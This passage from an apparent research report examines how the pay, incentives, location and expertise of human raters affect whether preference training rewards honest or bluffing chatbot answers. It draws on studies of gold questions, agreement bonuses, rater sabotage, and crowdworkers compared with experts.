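Pay can also encourage raters to bluff. Someone who earns a fixed amount for each correct answer should always guess, like Kalai and colleagues' exam students. *Double or Nothing* (2014) compares this kind of pay with a scheme that lets workers skip questions, in nine MTurk experiments that each had 35 workers per scheme. Suppose a correct answer to a gold question raises a rater's bonus by 25%, a wrong one cancels the bonus and a skip leaves it unchanged. To maximize average earnings, the rater should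 then answer only when more than 80% sure.

### Gold questions that raters can't recognise

Liu, Cai and colleagues also tested two kinds of gold question on 90 raters from Prolific. Each rater saw nine pairs of chatbot answers and chose the safer answer in each. Two of the nine pairs were gold questions. For half the raters, these looked like all the others. The other half saw an added line that identified the question as an attention check and gave the answer to select for the bonus.

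Both groups got the same offer, a fixed payment plus a bonus of half that amount for getting both gold questions right. The task description said that the gold questions would look similar to the others. The researchers compared how well the two groups did on the seven ordinary questions.

| Type of gold question | Accuracy of raters who got both right | Accuracy of raters who missed at least one | Difference |
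|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Looks like an ordinary question | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The hidden questions separated accurate raters from inaccurate ones better than an instruction to select the second answer, which shows only whether someone is reading. If raters can recognise the gold questions, they can answer those carefully, click through the rest and still earn the bonus.

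All raters were offered the same pay, so the experiment cannot show that the bonus made them more careful. It compares ways of detecting care. With only 45 raters in each group and seven ordinary questions per rater, the difference between the two gaps is uncertain.

The choice of gold questions also limits what they can detect. Liu and colleagues used a reward model to find pairs in which one answer was almost certain to be preferred. This method is practical, and on most of the datasets they tried, the model agreed with human labels on more than 90% of its most certain pairs. But those labels may themselves be wrong. If earlier raters often approved convincing falsehoods, a reward model trained on their labels could supply gold questions with the wrong answer marked as correct, and a careful rater who caught the falsehood would lose the bonus.

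Even accurate gold questions may be too easy. A rater can reject every obviously dangerous or nonsensical answer and still miss an invented citation. To reward raters for catching convincing errors, the developer would need to include such errors in the gold questions and have someone who knows the facts write or check those questions.

### A bonus for the popular answer

Developers who have no known answers to check raters against can instead pay them for agreeing with one another, but this can go wrong. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right and 20% are wrong. Most raters approve all the right answers but notice only the clumsily written wrong ones, which make up 40% of the wrong answers. A new rater earns a bonus each time their verdict matches another rater's.

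| What the new rater does | Wrong answers caught | Verdicts that match | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Checks everything and makes no mistakes | 100% | 88% | 0.52 |
| Approves everything without reading it | 0% | 92% | 0 |
| Rejects only the clumsy errors | 40% | 100% | 1 |

When pay depends on matching other raters, a perfect rater earns less than someone who approves every answer without reading it, because most raters miss more than half of the errors. If they caught more than half, the perfect rater would match them more often, but the extra pay might not make up for the extra time.

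The last column uses a measure that corrects for agreement by chance. James warns that the simple percentage of matching labels can exaggerate reliability, particularly when one label is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, $P_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $P_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Basing the bonus on kappa would remove the reward for approving everything. But a rater who copied the majority's mistakes would still earn the most, because kappa corrects only for agreement by chance, which doesn't include shared mistakes.

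Agreement bonuses can improve accuracy when most raters lean toward the right answer. In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, Horton, Chen and Shaw tested social and financial incentives on MTurk. Workers were most accurate when their pay depended on anticipating how others would answer the same questions. According to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), workers without an incentive got an average of 2.08 answers right. Asking workers to predict their peers' answers added almost half a correct answer to that average, and so did penalizing them for disagreeing with others.

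Having to think about other people's answers may have made workers consider the questions more carefully. Their answers were also better than chance overall, so the popular answer was often a useful guide to the right one. But when a model bluffs convincingly, most raters may approve its answer. A bonus for agreement would then discourage the one rater who had looked up the answer's citation from rejecting it.

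### Raters who stop judging

Some raters don't try to find the better answer. One contractor told Cox about choosing at random or picking the worst output, and said the bad choices were deliberate sabotage. The contractor had felt guilty about doing this kind of work at first. Cox does not report that any of the sabotage affected OpenAI.

Suppose that attentive raters choose the better answer 70% of the time. A rater who clicks at random chooses it 50% of the time, and a saboteur who always recognises and picks the worse answer never chooses it. Replacing an attentive rater with a saboteur therefore does 3.5 times as much damage as replacing one with a random clicker. But if only 1% of raters were saboteurs and the rest were attentive, the better answer would still win 69.3% of comparisons.

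Gold questions should catch a consistent saboteur quickly, unless the saboteur recognises them. They are less useful against a rater who hands the work to a chatbot, since the chatbot may answer them correctly. Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) estimated that between 33% and 46% of MTurk workers used a language model when asked to summarise medical abstracts. The share may have been lower among raters who only choose between two answers, since that takes less effort than writing a summary.

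Cox's sources suggest that OpenAI's contractors still use AI despite the ban. One said they saw people using it "all the time" and that this was almost the only thing that would get someone removed immediately. Under an internal document, reviewers must judge the overall pattern of someone's work and not rely on AI-detection software, which the document describes as unreliable. They also must not reveal why they suspect a contractor, because this would make AI use easier to hide.

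This kind of enforcement could remove innocent people who work quickly or whose writing resembles a chatbot's. It also misses people whose AI use leaves no visible signs. The numbers of dismissals and suspicious submissions therefore don't measure how many ratings come from AI.

Two of the three OpenAI contractors Cox interviewed worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that it hires experts for their "expertise and judgement", that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule. Mercor did not address why people risk their jobs by breaking it.

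Low pay alone does not seem to explain the behaviour. One dismissed contractor felt their work contributed nothing to society, and the saboteur wanted to harm the models. Workers may also resent what they are building. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, 52% thought they were training AI to replace other people's jobs and 36% thought it would replace their own. The survey did not measure whether these beliefs affected how they worked.

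Higher pay could make cheating more attractive if the vendor pays per task. A rater who uses a chatbot to complete four tasks an hour instead of two doubles their hourly income, and the extra income is larger when each task pays more. A rater paid by the hour gains only free time from cheating, unless the vendor also sets a target that is hard to meet without a chatbot.

Managers sometimes encourage the same shortcut. Andrew Lauzon, a union member and "super rater" at GlobalLogic, said in an interview quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity that supervisors told raters, who were supposed to be improving Google's AI models, to ask Gemini about things they did not know instead of spending an hour researching them. If a Gemini response cites a study that does not exist, and Gemini repeats the error when asked about it, a rater who follows this advice will approve the citation.

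## Does it matter which country the ratings come from?

AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, which found a median wage of $15 an hour, covered only the United States. According to Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), the sociologist Antonio Casilli interviewed online data workers from 30 countries and found that most live where wages are low, though the industry is expanding in America and Europe.

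The best-known example of low pay involved labelling harmful text, not rating chatbots' answers. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), published in TIME, describes about three dozen people in Kenya who worked for Sama, an outsourcing firm. From late 2021, they read passages about sexual abuse, hate speech and violence and labelled what each one contained. OpenAI used the labels to build a tool that detects such text, and later added it to ChatGPT. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama told TIME that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour and that the contract rate also covered benefits, managers and infrastructure.

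A careless label in this job could let abusive text through or block harmless text, but it could not teach a model to bluff, because the workers were not comparing true answers with false ones.

Other African workers do train chatbots. Arends and Cleary spent a year investigating the companies that recruit them and analysed thousands of job advertisements from one of those companies, Mindrift. Tech Policy Press' *How AI hype masks the exploitation of African workers* says the investigation included interviews with workers in Nigeria, South Africa and Kenya.

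Reported pay varies widely, even for similar work:

| Place | Work | Reported pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Labelling toxic text for OpenAI | $1.32 to $2 an hour after tax | Perrigo |
| Colombia | Tasks on five data-labelling platforms | 5 to 25 cents a task | Dawn |
| Portugal | Language work for Outlier | About $4 an hour, counting unpaid time | AlgorithmWatch |
| Germany | Work for Outlier | About $7 an hour, counting unpaid time | AlgorithmWatch |
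| United Kingdom | Writing prompts and rating answers for Outlier | $15 an hour, or about $11 counting unpaid training | AlgorithmWatch |

Most of these figures come from one worker each, so they don't show what is typical in a country. Pay also depends on skill. Outlier has advertised $30 to $50 an hour for experts in biology, Malay or programming in Spanish.

### Many raters of English answers live in the United States

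Nvidia's open HelpSteer datasets show that raters' locations can change from one project to the next. *HelpSteer* (2023) used about 200 raters and *HelpSteer2* (2024) about 1,000, all based in the United States. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which added 13 other languages, used more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries or regions.

Anthropic's raters for an influential 2022 study were also all in the United States, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose. For the later Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic said only that it worked with several data work platforms. Google's raters include Americans too, such as the GlobalLogic worker from Texas.

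OpenAI's early raters were more mixed in nationality. Ouyang and colleagues report that of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), 45% of the 21 raters who responded to a survey were American and 30% Filipino. Nationality may differ from where someone lives, and the InstructGPT survey does not break down pay by country.

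A rater's country could affect ratings through local wages and bargaining power, language, knowledge of local facts, or norms about directness and doubt.

### Local wages and bargaining power

The same pay can be worth much more to a rater in one country than in another. Perrigo reports that the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour at the time. A job rating answers at $15 an hour would pay nearly ten times as much, so a rater there could lose far more by failing a quality check than a rater in London. That would make the threat of removal stronger, which can lead raters to work either more carefully or more hastily.

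Raters also differ in how easily they can challenge a vendor. One worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that they had compared pairs of AI answers for Outlier for around three days and earned roughly $20 to $30, but that Outlier suspended their account for an alleged policy breach and never paid them. A vendor can also leave a country, as Scale AI did when it closed its Remotasks platform in Nigeria. In Nairobi, about 800 workers have formed the Data Labelers Association, which in October 2025 was preparing a code of conduct for the platforms.

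None of this reporting measures how many errors the workers missed. Comparing ratings from two countries would not isolate the effect of wages. According to *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Scale AI sets pay partly by the local cost of living and partly by the project and the skills it needs, so raters in two countries may differ in living costs, projects and skills as well as pay.

Good pay does not guarantee attention. For *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) paid 400 people, most of them in Africa, an average of $15 an hour, but excluded 46.8% of them, mainly for failing attention checks. This doesn't show that Africans are less careful, since the study had no comparison group from elsewhere and other online studies have excluded similar shares.

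### The claim about "delve"

The most popular theory about the effect of raters' location is that ChatGPT overuses "delve" because of its African trainers. Alex Hern made this argument in a 2024 Guardian article, which *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) quotes at length. He argued that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English, that Nigerian workers used it in the examples they wrote for the model, and that the model copied them.

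Evidence that "delve" is especially Nigerian is weak. Ugwuanyi searched a large collection of online news and found "delve into" most often in Asian countries, including Malaysia and India. Nigeria and Ghana were not near the top. But some of these articles date from after ChatGPT's release, so chatbots may have written part of them. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, checked 21 overused words in an older collection, the International Corpus of English, and found that no variety of English stood out. But most varieties had only about a million words, which is very little for studying a rare word.

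In *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, Chooi (2026) found "delve" about four times as often in Nigerian texts as in American ones, but the Nigerian figure is based on only five uses of the word.

Chooi then looked for the raters' influence by comparing Meta's Llama 2, released before Remotasks closed in Nigeria, with Llama 3.1, released after. If Nigerian raters had put "delve" into the models, it should have become rarer once they left. But Llama 3.1 used it more often, 12 times compared with 7 in samples of similar size. Relative to the untrained versions, though, Llama 2's use rose slightly more (about eightfold, compared with sixfold). The untrained versions had used the word only once or twice, so Chooi draws no conclusion about "delve".

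The results for overall style are more suggestive. Chooi compared how often two-word phrases appeared in each model's answers and in samples of American and Nigerian English. The Jensen-Shannon distance, or JSD, is 0 when two sets of frequencies are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. For a model $M$, Chooi calculated

$$\Delta = \text{JSD}(M, \text{American}) - \text{JSD}(M, \text{Nigerian})$$

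A higher $\Delta$ means the model is closer to Nigerian English. The untrained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 had similar values. Training raised $\Delta$ for Llama 2 and lowered it slightly for Llama 3.1. The trained Llama 2 also preferred "it is" to "it's", which fits the formal style that Nigerian schools teach.

Nigerian raters are one possible explanation, but Chooi infers their involvement from Meta's likely use of Scale AI. Meta may also have changed other parts of its training between the two models. The samples of English also differ in kind. All the Nigerian texts were written, while phrases typical of the American sample, such as "do you" and "i was", look more like conversation or fiction. Formal writing avoids contractions in most countries, so the measure may reflect formality.

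Chatbots don't reproduce African English in general. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) found that the features that distinguish Nigerian and Kenyan English mostly disappeared from the chatbot's replies, even when the user's message contained them.

### What raters' word choices show

Raters might still prefer words they rarely use themselves. Juzek and Ward first tested this with 201 people in India, who compared scientific abstracts with and without the overused words. The raters had no significant preference overall, but they liked abstracts less when "delve" appeared in the first sentence, possibly because some of them already associated the word with AI.

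For their 2025 study, Juzek and Ward improved the test:

1. They gave two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one with training on human preferences and one without, the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts to continue.
2. They identified the words that the trained version used more. "Nuanced", for example, rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words.
3. They generated thousands of new abstracts and chose 30 pairs. The abstracts in each pair had the same subject and similar lengths, but one contained many more of these words. None contained "delve".
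4. They asked the 400 recruits, 90% of them in Africa and 10% in Southeast Asia, which abstract in each pair they preferred.

After exclusions, 52.4% of 4,039 choices favoured the abstract with more of the overused words. Training with a weak penalty ($\lambda = 0.1$) would multiply the odds of the favoured version by about 2.6, according to the formula from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's stress example.

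This is evidence that human ratings can influence a model's vocabulary. It doesn't show that African raters caused the effect, because nobody from Europe or North America judged the same pairs. Juzek and Ward say that the raters' age, location, dialect or task could each explain the preference.

The study also doesn't show whether the raters rewarded falsehoods, since a model can use "delve" in either a true or a false sentence. Both abstracts in a pair came from the same list of keywords, and the researchers did not ask anyone to check the abstracts' accuracy.

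However, one of Juzek and Ward's explanations could be relevant to honesty. They suggest that people who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality. If so, they could also approve a false answer because it sounds scholarly. This would result from hurry or lack of expertise, and it could happen in any country.

Working in a second language could also make errors harder to notice, but native speakers can miss them too. Hosking and colleagues' raters were all native English speakers, and they seem to have missed most of the factual errors in assertive answers.

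### Knowledge of local facts

A rater in Lagos may immediately recognise a false claim about Nigerian school exams that a rater in Ohio would approve. The Ohio rater has the same advantage on questions about that state's driving tests.

Raters' countries can affect bluffing even if neither rater is better overall. Suppose two raters from different countries each catch 70% of errors about their own country and 30% of errors about the other's. If half the questions concern each country and the developer assigns them at random, both raters catch 50% of errors. If the developer sends each question to the rater who knows the place, both catch 70%. In the example where honesty scores higher than bluffing only if raters catch more than 62.5% of wrong answers, this change alone would be enough to stop rewarding bluffs.

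OpenAI's instructions for evaluating InstructGPT told raters that "the president" does not necessarily mean the American president, and that "football" shouldn't mean American football. This warns raters against assuming that every user is American, but it doesn't give them the knowledge to check an answer about another country.

Web searches can make up for some missing knowledge, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* encouraged its raters to check facts this way. How much searching helps probably depends on how much time raters have and whether the relevant sources are online in a language they read. No published study seems to have measured how much better raters are at catching false claims about their own country.

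### Norms about directness and doubt

Saying "I'm not sure" may seem polite or responsible in some places and incompetent in others. If raters applied these norms when rating, a model could learn to hedge more or less depending on who rated it. This is the most direct way culture could affect honesty, but there is very little evidence for it.

Ugwuanyi discusses a LinkedIn post in which Rohit Aggarwal, an AI researcher, wondered whether ChatGPT writes very polite emails because of Nigerian raters. Aggarwal offered no data, and an email can be full of compliments without expressing doubt.

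*HelpSteer3-Preference* reports that raters from two vendors differed in how strongly they preferred one answer to another, but this doesn't show that country affects ratings. Raters could call an answer slightly better, better or much better than another. Scale AI's raters, who judged general, scientific and programming questions, often chose the stronger options. Translated's raters, who judged answers in languages other than English, more often chose "slightly better". The paper suggests that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual questions were easier and produced more similar answers.

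Neither explanation is enough by itself. Scale AI's raters had given mostly mild judgments in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, but they later gave strong ones on programming questions from the same source as the multilingual questions. A rater who says "slightly better" is also expressing doubt about the comparison, and might still prefer answers that express no doubt.

### Comparing raters from several countries

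*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains conversations between 1,500 people born in 75 countries and 21 language models, along with the people's scores for the models' replies. Everyone used the same website and earned £9 an hour, so nominal pay could not explain why their ratings differed. Most participants said it was important for a model to be factual, but the qualities they called important in general were only weakly related to the reasons they gave for preferring particular answers.

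PRISM can't show which participants were best at catching errors. They wrote their own prompts, so people in different countries judged different answers. The researchers also steered many of the conversations towards personal values and controversial subjects, where many questions have no correct answer. All the participants spoke English, and as a group they were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

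Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) came closer to a controlled comparison in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They gave 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India questions from the same set of 60, translated where necessary. Each question had the same four answers in every country, and the answers reflected different values, such as religious tradition or individual freedom. People within each country disagreed widely, so a rater's nationality would be a poor guide to which answer they preferred. The study didn't test whether nationality is also a poor guide to how well raters spot false answers or how much doubt they tolerate.

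A reward model's opinions don't reveal where its raters lived. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models on opinion surveys and found that their opinions most closely matched those of people from the South with less formal education. The surveys covered only people in the United States, and the study did not trace the models' opinions back to their raters.

No study appears to have separated the effect of a rater's country on error detection from the effects of pay, time and training. To do so, researchers would have to give raters in several countries the same training, the same time limit and the same answers containing known errors. They would also have to decide what equal pay means, since the same hourly rate can be ordinary in one country and unusually high in another.

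## Do experts reward honest answers more than lay raters do?

Until late 2024, guidelines told the GlobalLogic raters who worked on Google's Gemini to skip tasks if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". Google reversed this rule in December 2024, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relies on internal guidance seen by TechCrunch. The new guidelines tell raters not to skip prompts that "require specialized domain knowledge", but to rate the parts they understand and note that they don't know the subject. Raters may still skip a task if much of the information is missing, or if the content is harmful and requires a special consent form.

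One contractor had thought that skipping a prompt improved accuracy "by giving it to someone better". This is true if the prompt then goes to a rater who knows the subject, and even if it doesn't, skipping avoids a false label the contractor might have added.

In a reply to TechCrunch quoted in Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024), Google spokesperson Shira McNamara said that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect Google's algorithms. The company later repeated the point about algorithms to the Guardian. Google told Engadget that the new wording wouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters judge only the parts they understand. The company also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a test it had released that week. But that test checks answers against material supplied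 with the question, so it provides little evidence about advice that Gemini gives from memory.

Google's argument works if raters score each quality separately. Someone who knows no medicine can fairly say that an answer about blood thinners is well organised. But if the same person also has to give an overall score, layout and tone may affect it more than whether the dose is correct. In Hosking and colleagues' study, raters missed most of the factual errors in assertive answers, even on everyday subjects.

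### Lawyers at $400 an hour

By 2026, AI developers were also paying subject experts high rates. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. According to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026), Mercor supplies OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with tens of thousands of part-time professionals.

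Most of these workers earn far less than the top rates. The Star reports that Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors a little over $4 million a day. That is an average of about $133 each, which a lawyer on $400 an hour would earn in 20 minutes. Rates also differ between platforms. On 4 December 2026, *The AI Training Rate Card*, a comparison of advertised US pay by the job board AITraining.jobs, listed $300 an hour at one platform for work in law, medicine and finance, and $24 at another.

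Well-paid experts can face the same pressures as other raters. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for *You Could Be Next*, a report for The Verge and New York Magazine that 凤凰网 published in Chinese. Nearly all said that demands grew during a project while the time allowed and the pay shrank. Katya, the writer who lost her first Mercor project after two days, later did almost the same work for $8 an hour less. She also had to find questions the model couldn't answer, with no extra time.

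A retail specialist in Dzieza's report had eight hours for each task at first, then five, then three and a half. She turned off the software that monitored her screen and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a question they couldn't answer. This risked her job, because Mercor removes people who use AI. The developer was paying for her knowledge of retail, but some of what it got came from two chatbots.

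Chris, a television writer, kept doing the work himself but hid how long it took. He stopped the timer while he read the instructions, and when he ran over the time limit he stopped it again and carried on unpaid. A vendor that looked only at his recorded hours would conclude that the limit was long enough.

Some experts earn a lot from the work. A Longreads excerpt from Dzieza's report mentions a playwright who makes $10,000 a month. But the income is unreliable. In her own account, also excerpted on Longreads, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler says companies hired and fired her on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor replied that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change".

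These reports show that developers pay for expertise and that some experts lack the time to use it, but none of the reports measures the quality of the experts' judgments.

### Graduates and crowdworkers

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) compared how two groups of raters judged answers with planted errors. GPT-4 wrote correct and faulty answers to each of 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. Minor errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers. Major errors were false facts or bad advice, such as drinking ten cups of coffee a day to relax. The answers were about 50 or 100 words long, and some accurate ones contained spelling or grammar mistakes.

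Wu and Aji recruited 377 crowdworkers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk. All had completed more than 5,000 tasks with a success rate of at least 99%. The second group, whom Wu and Aji call experts, were 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. "Graduates" is a better name for this group because they were not specialists in the subjects of the questions, which Wu and Aji had chosen because anyone could judge them.

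Raters saw two answers and picked the better one or declared a tie. Wu and Aji turned the results into Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every type of answer starts at about 1,000 points, then gains points when it wins and loses them when it loses. The expected result between answers $A$ and $B$, with a tie counting as half a win, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their ratings. This is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale, with one reward-model point equal to about 174 Elo points.

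When Wu and Aji asked crowdworkers to judge accuracy separately from helpfulness and language, short correct answers scored 963 and short answers with several major errors scored 955. At those scores, the correct answer would win about 51% of the time. Asking directly about accuracy was not enough to make these raters notice or penalise serious errors.

The next table applies the formula to the ratings for overall quality. "Long" means about 100 words and "short" about 50.

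| First answer | Second answer | Crowdworkers prefer the first | Graduates prefer the first |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Short, correct | Short, several major errors | 55% | 76% |
| Long, correct | Long, several major errors | 59% | 83% |
| Short, correct | Long, several major errors | 42% | 69% |
| Long, correct | Long, one minor error | 52% | 54% |
| Short, correct | Long, one minor error | 35% | 35% |

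The graduates were much better at rejecting answers with several major errors. Crowdworkers preferred a long answer full of bad advice to a short correct one, while the graduates usually chose the correct answer.

Training could widen this difference. Suppose a model gives short answers, half of them correct and half with major errors, and a reward model reproduces each group's preferences exactly. With strong optimisation ($\beta = 3$ in Shapira and colleagues' formula), the model trained on crowdworkers' labels would give the correct answer 64% of the time, compared with 97% for the one trained on graduates' labels.

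But the graduates' advantage disappeared when an answer had a single minor error. They barely preferred a correct answer to one with an invented name or a wrong number, and both groups favoured a long answer with such an error over a short correct one. An invented study on naps is closer to this kind of error than to a recommendation to drink ten cups of coffee. Raters also most need to catch this kind of bluff, because nothing else in the answer reveals it.

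The graduates judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so their ratings are less precise than the crowdworkers'. They took about two minutes per comparison, which may be longer than the crowdworkers spent, since the crowdworkers had to wait only 20 seconds before submitting a choice. Wu and Aji did not try to separate the effects of education and time.

A judge may notice an error and still not penalise it. When GPT-4 rated the same answers, it sometimes identified major errors in a long answer but still rated it above a short, correct one. A human expert who values detail could do the same.

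### Doctors with different levels of experience

Medicine provides a test with real specialists. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, took 70 questions that health workers, almost all physicians, had sent to a drug information centre in Hannover in 2023. For each question, three doctors compared the centre's own answer with one from ChatGPT 3.5, without being told which was which. The "beginner" had one year of professional experience, the "advanced" doctor had four, and the "expert", a specialist in clinical pharmacology, had 23.

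| | Beginner | Advanced | Expert |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Preferred the physicians' answer | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Reported a false statement in ChatGPT's answer | 45.7% | 32.9% | 55.7% |
| Reported a false statement in the physicians' answer | 5.7% | 7.1% | 17.1% |

The doctors preferred nearly the same answers regardless of experience, so a reward model trained on any of their choices would have learned nearly the same thing. All three also gave the physicians' answers a median of 5 out of 5 for quality of information and ChatGPT's a 2.

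The number of errors reported didn't rise steadily with experience. The expert reported the most and the advanced doctor the fewest. Of the ChatGPT answers that the expert marked as wrong, the advanced doctor marked at most 59% and the beginner at most 82%. These limits assume that the expert also marked every answer the other doctor did. With only one doctor at each level, these differences could be between individuals and have little to do with experience.

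The expert may also have applied a stricter standard. The doctors sometimes counted missing information as an error, which partly explains the complaints about their colleagues' answers. No independent list of errors existed, so the percentages don't measure the share of actual errors that raters caught. Agreement about which answers contained false statements was also low, at 0.49 (where 1 is perfect), compared with 0.94 for which answer was better.

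Bias against chatbots could also explain the doctors' near-unanimous preference, since they correctly identified ChatGPT's answers at least 98.6% of the time. All three doctors also co-wrote the study. Still, some of ChatGPT's errors were serious enough to justify a low score. It described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller, and tazobactam, which doctors give together with an antibiotic, as a sedative.

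ChatGPT's answers were also much longer, with a median of 186 words compared with 77. Length didn't sway these doctors, although it had influenced Wu and Aji's graduates. A doctor who needs to know whether two drugs interact may not want to read a general essay about both.

Other medical evaluators have reached very different conclusions. Krichevsky and colleagues describe a Danish study by Helgestad and colleagues, in which evaluators rated ChatGPT 3.5's answers as equal to or better than physicians' answers on 39 of 49 medication questions, and GPT-4's on 48 of 49. Those evaluators were neither blinded nor independent. In a study by Ayers and colleagues, three evaluators compared answers to patients' questions from an online forum. The evaluators rated ChatGPT's answers higher for quality and empathy but did not assess their factual accuracy.

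These studies used old models, and none can show how well a lay rater would have done. A person with no medical training might not know that Actrapid is insulin, but could find out in seconds by searching. An interaction between two less familiar drugs would be harder to check.

### Claimed and tested expertise

A rater's credentials may not match the task. The Longreads excerpt from Dzieza's report mentions a chemist who had at various times found work demonstrating poker and singing for AI. Katya came to Mercor through a copywriting advertisement, and one of her projects was rating conversations in which people in Malaysia and Vietnam seemed to be practising their English.

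Vendors also need to verify raters' claims of expertise. PYMNTS reports that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, the website that supplied raters for several of the studies above. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) shows that people's descriptions of themselves can be a poor guide to their expertise. Participants read Reddit comments and decided whether "they" referred to a group, to one particular person, or to anyone of a certain kind. In one comment, the writer complained about "seeing them post on social media", and only an earlier comment in the thread revealed that "them" was a single artist.

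Each of the 73 participants judged 48 comments, which took about an hour.

| Group | People | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Crowdworkers who said they had expertise in English language | 41 | 68.5% |
| Crowdworkers who did not | 25 | 69.0% |
| Students chosen for good results in linguistics classes | 7 | 80.8% |

The crowdworkers who claimed expertise did no better than the others. Hartmann suspects that many of them did not take "English language", one of Prolific's categories, to mean linguistics. If so, the result is weak evidence about whether studying language helps.

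The students did better than the crowdworkers, even though English was their second language. This suggests that a developer can learn more from a rater's record of doing well at similar work than from a ticked box. That is uncertain, though, because the group was small, the difference was not statistically significant, and two of the students had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English.

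Some crowdworkers were also good at the task. Hartmann removed participants who scored below chance on the comments that required opening the thread, then kept the more accurate half of the rest. Of these 20 people, 18 were crowdworkers, and the group averaged 78.5%. Testing revealed ability that people's descriptions of themselves had missed. But the average is somewhat inflated, because Hartmann chose the group partly by the same answers used to calculate it. A vendor would need to select raters with one set of questions and measure them on another.

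Tests can also penalise people who understand the subject better than whoever wrote the answer key. Hartmann's instructions classed "everyone" as plural, but many participants treated it as generic. Their comments led Hartmann to revise the classification for future work. Accepting their answers would have raised the selected group's average to only 79.7%, so the disputed cases explain little of the overall error rate. On a small set of gold questions, however, a knowledgeable rater could lose a bonus or a job because of one wrong answer in the key.

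Wu and Aji's crowdworkers show the limits of a different credential, a near-perfect record on the platform. A 99% success rate means that buyers accepted the work, but a rater could have earned it without checking facts if those buyers rarely checked them.

### Many lay raters or one expert

A developer could try to replace an expert with a group of cheaper raters. In Hartmann's study, the students and the crowdworkers who claimed expertise were right about 70% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right 86.2% of the time.

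But a majority vote makes detection worse when most raters miss the error, as in the earlier examples. At the top advertised rate of $400 an hour, one lawyer costs about as much as 27 lay raters at $15 an hour. If each lay rater independently recognises 40% of the false statements in legal answers, a majority of the 27 will recognise only about 14% of them. A lawyer who recognises 70% would be much better value. On questions where each lay rater is right 70% of the time, the group would do better.

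Voting among experts also would not correct a view that many of them share, such as the belief, common among Wu and Aji's graduates, that longer answers are more helpful. The three doctors' low agreement about errors is still a reason not to rely on any one expert, though it doesn't show which of them was right.

### What an expert can catch in fifteen minutes

Expertise should help most with errors that a rater can recognise without looking anything up. A pharmacologist, for example, knows at once that insulin is not a painkiller. Experts don't know the title of every paper in their field, though, so they may have to search to find out whether a cited paper exists, just as a lay rater would.

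An invented example separates knowledge from time. Let $a$ be the chance that a rater recognises an error just by reading, $c$ the chance that they have time to check the false claim, and $s$ the chance that checking reveals the error. The detection rate is then

$$d = a + (1-a)\,c\,s$$

In the earlier example of a task with 20 claims, a rater has time to check 65% of them in 30 minutes and 27.5% in 15. We assume that an expert recognises 60% of conceptual errors and 5% of invented citations by reading, and finds 95% of both kinds by checking. We also assume that a lay rater recognises 5% of conceptual errors and no invented citations by reading, but finds 50% of conceptual errors and 90% of invented citations by checking, since searching for a title takes little special knowledge.

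| Rater | Time limit | Conceptual errors caught | Invented citations caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Expert | 30 minutes | 85% | 64% |
| Expert | 15 minutes | 70% | 30% |
| Lay rater | 30 minutes | 36% | 59% |
| Lay rater | 15 minutes | 18% | 25% |

With these numbers, a lay rater with 30 minutes catches about twice as many invented citations as an expert with 15 minutes. The expert is still far better at catching conceptual errors. A developer that hires lawyers and then cuts their time limit could therefore get a model that makes fewer mistakes about legal principles but still invents cases.

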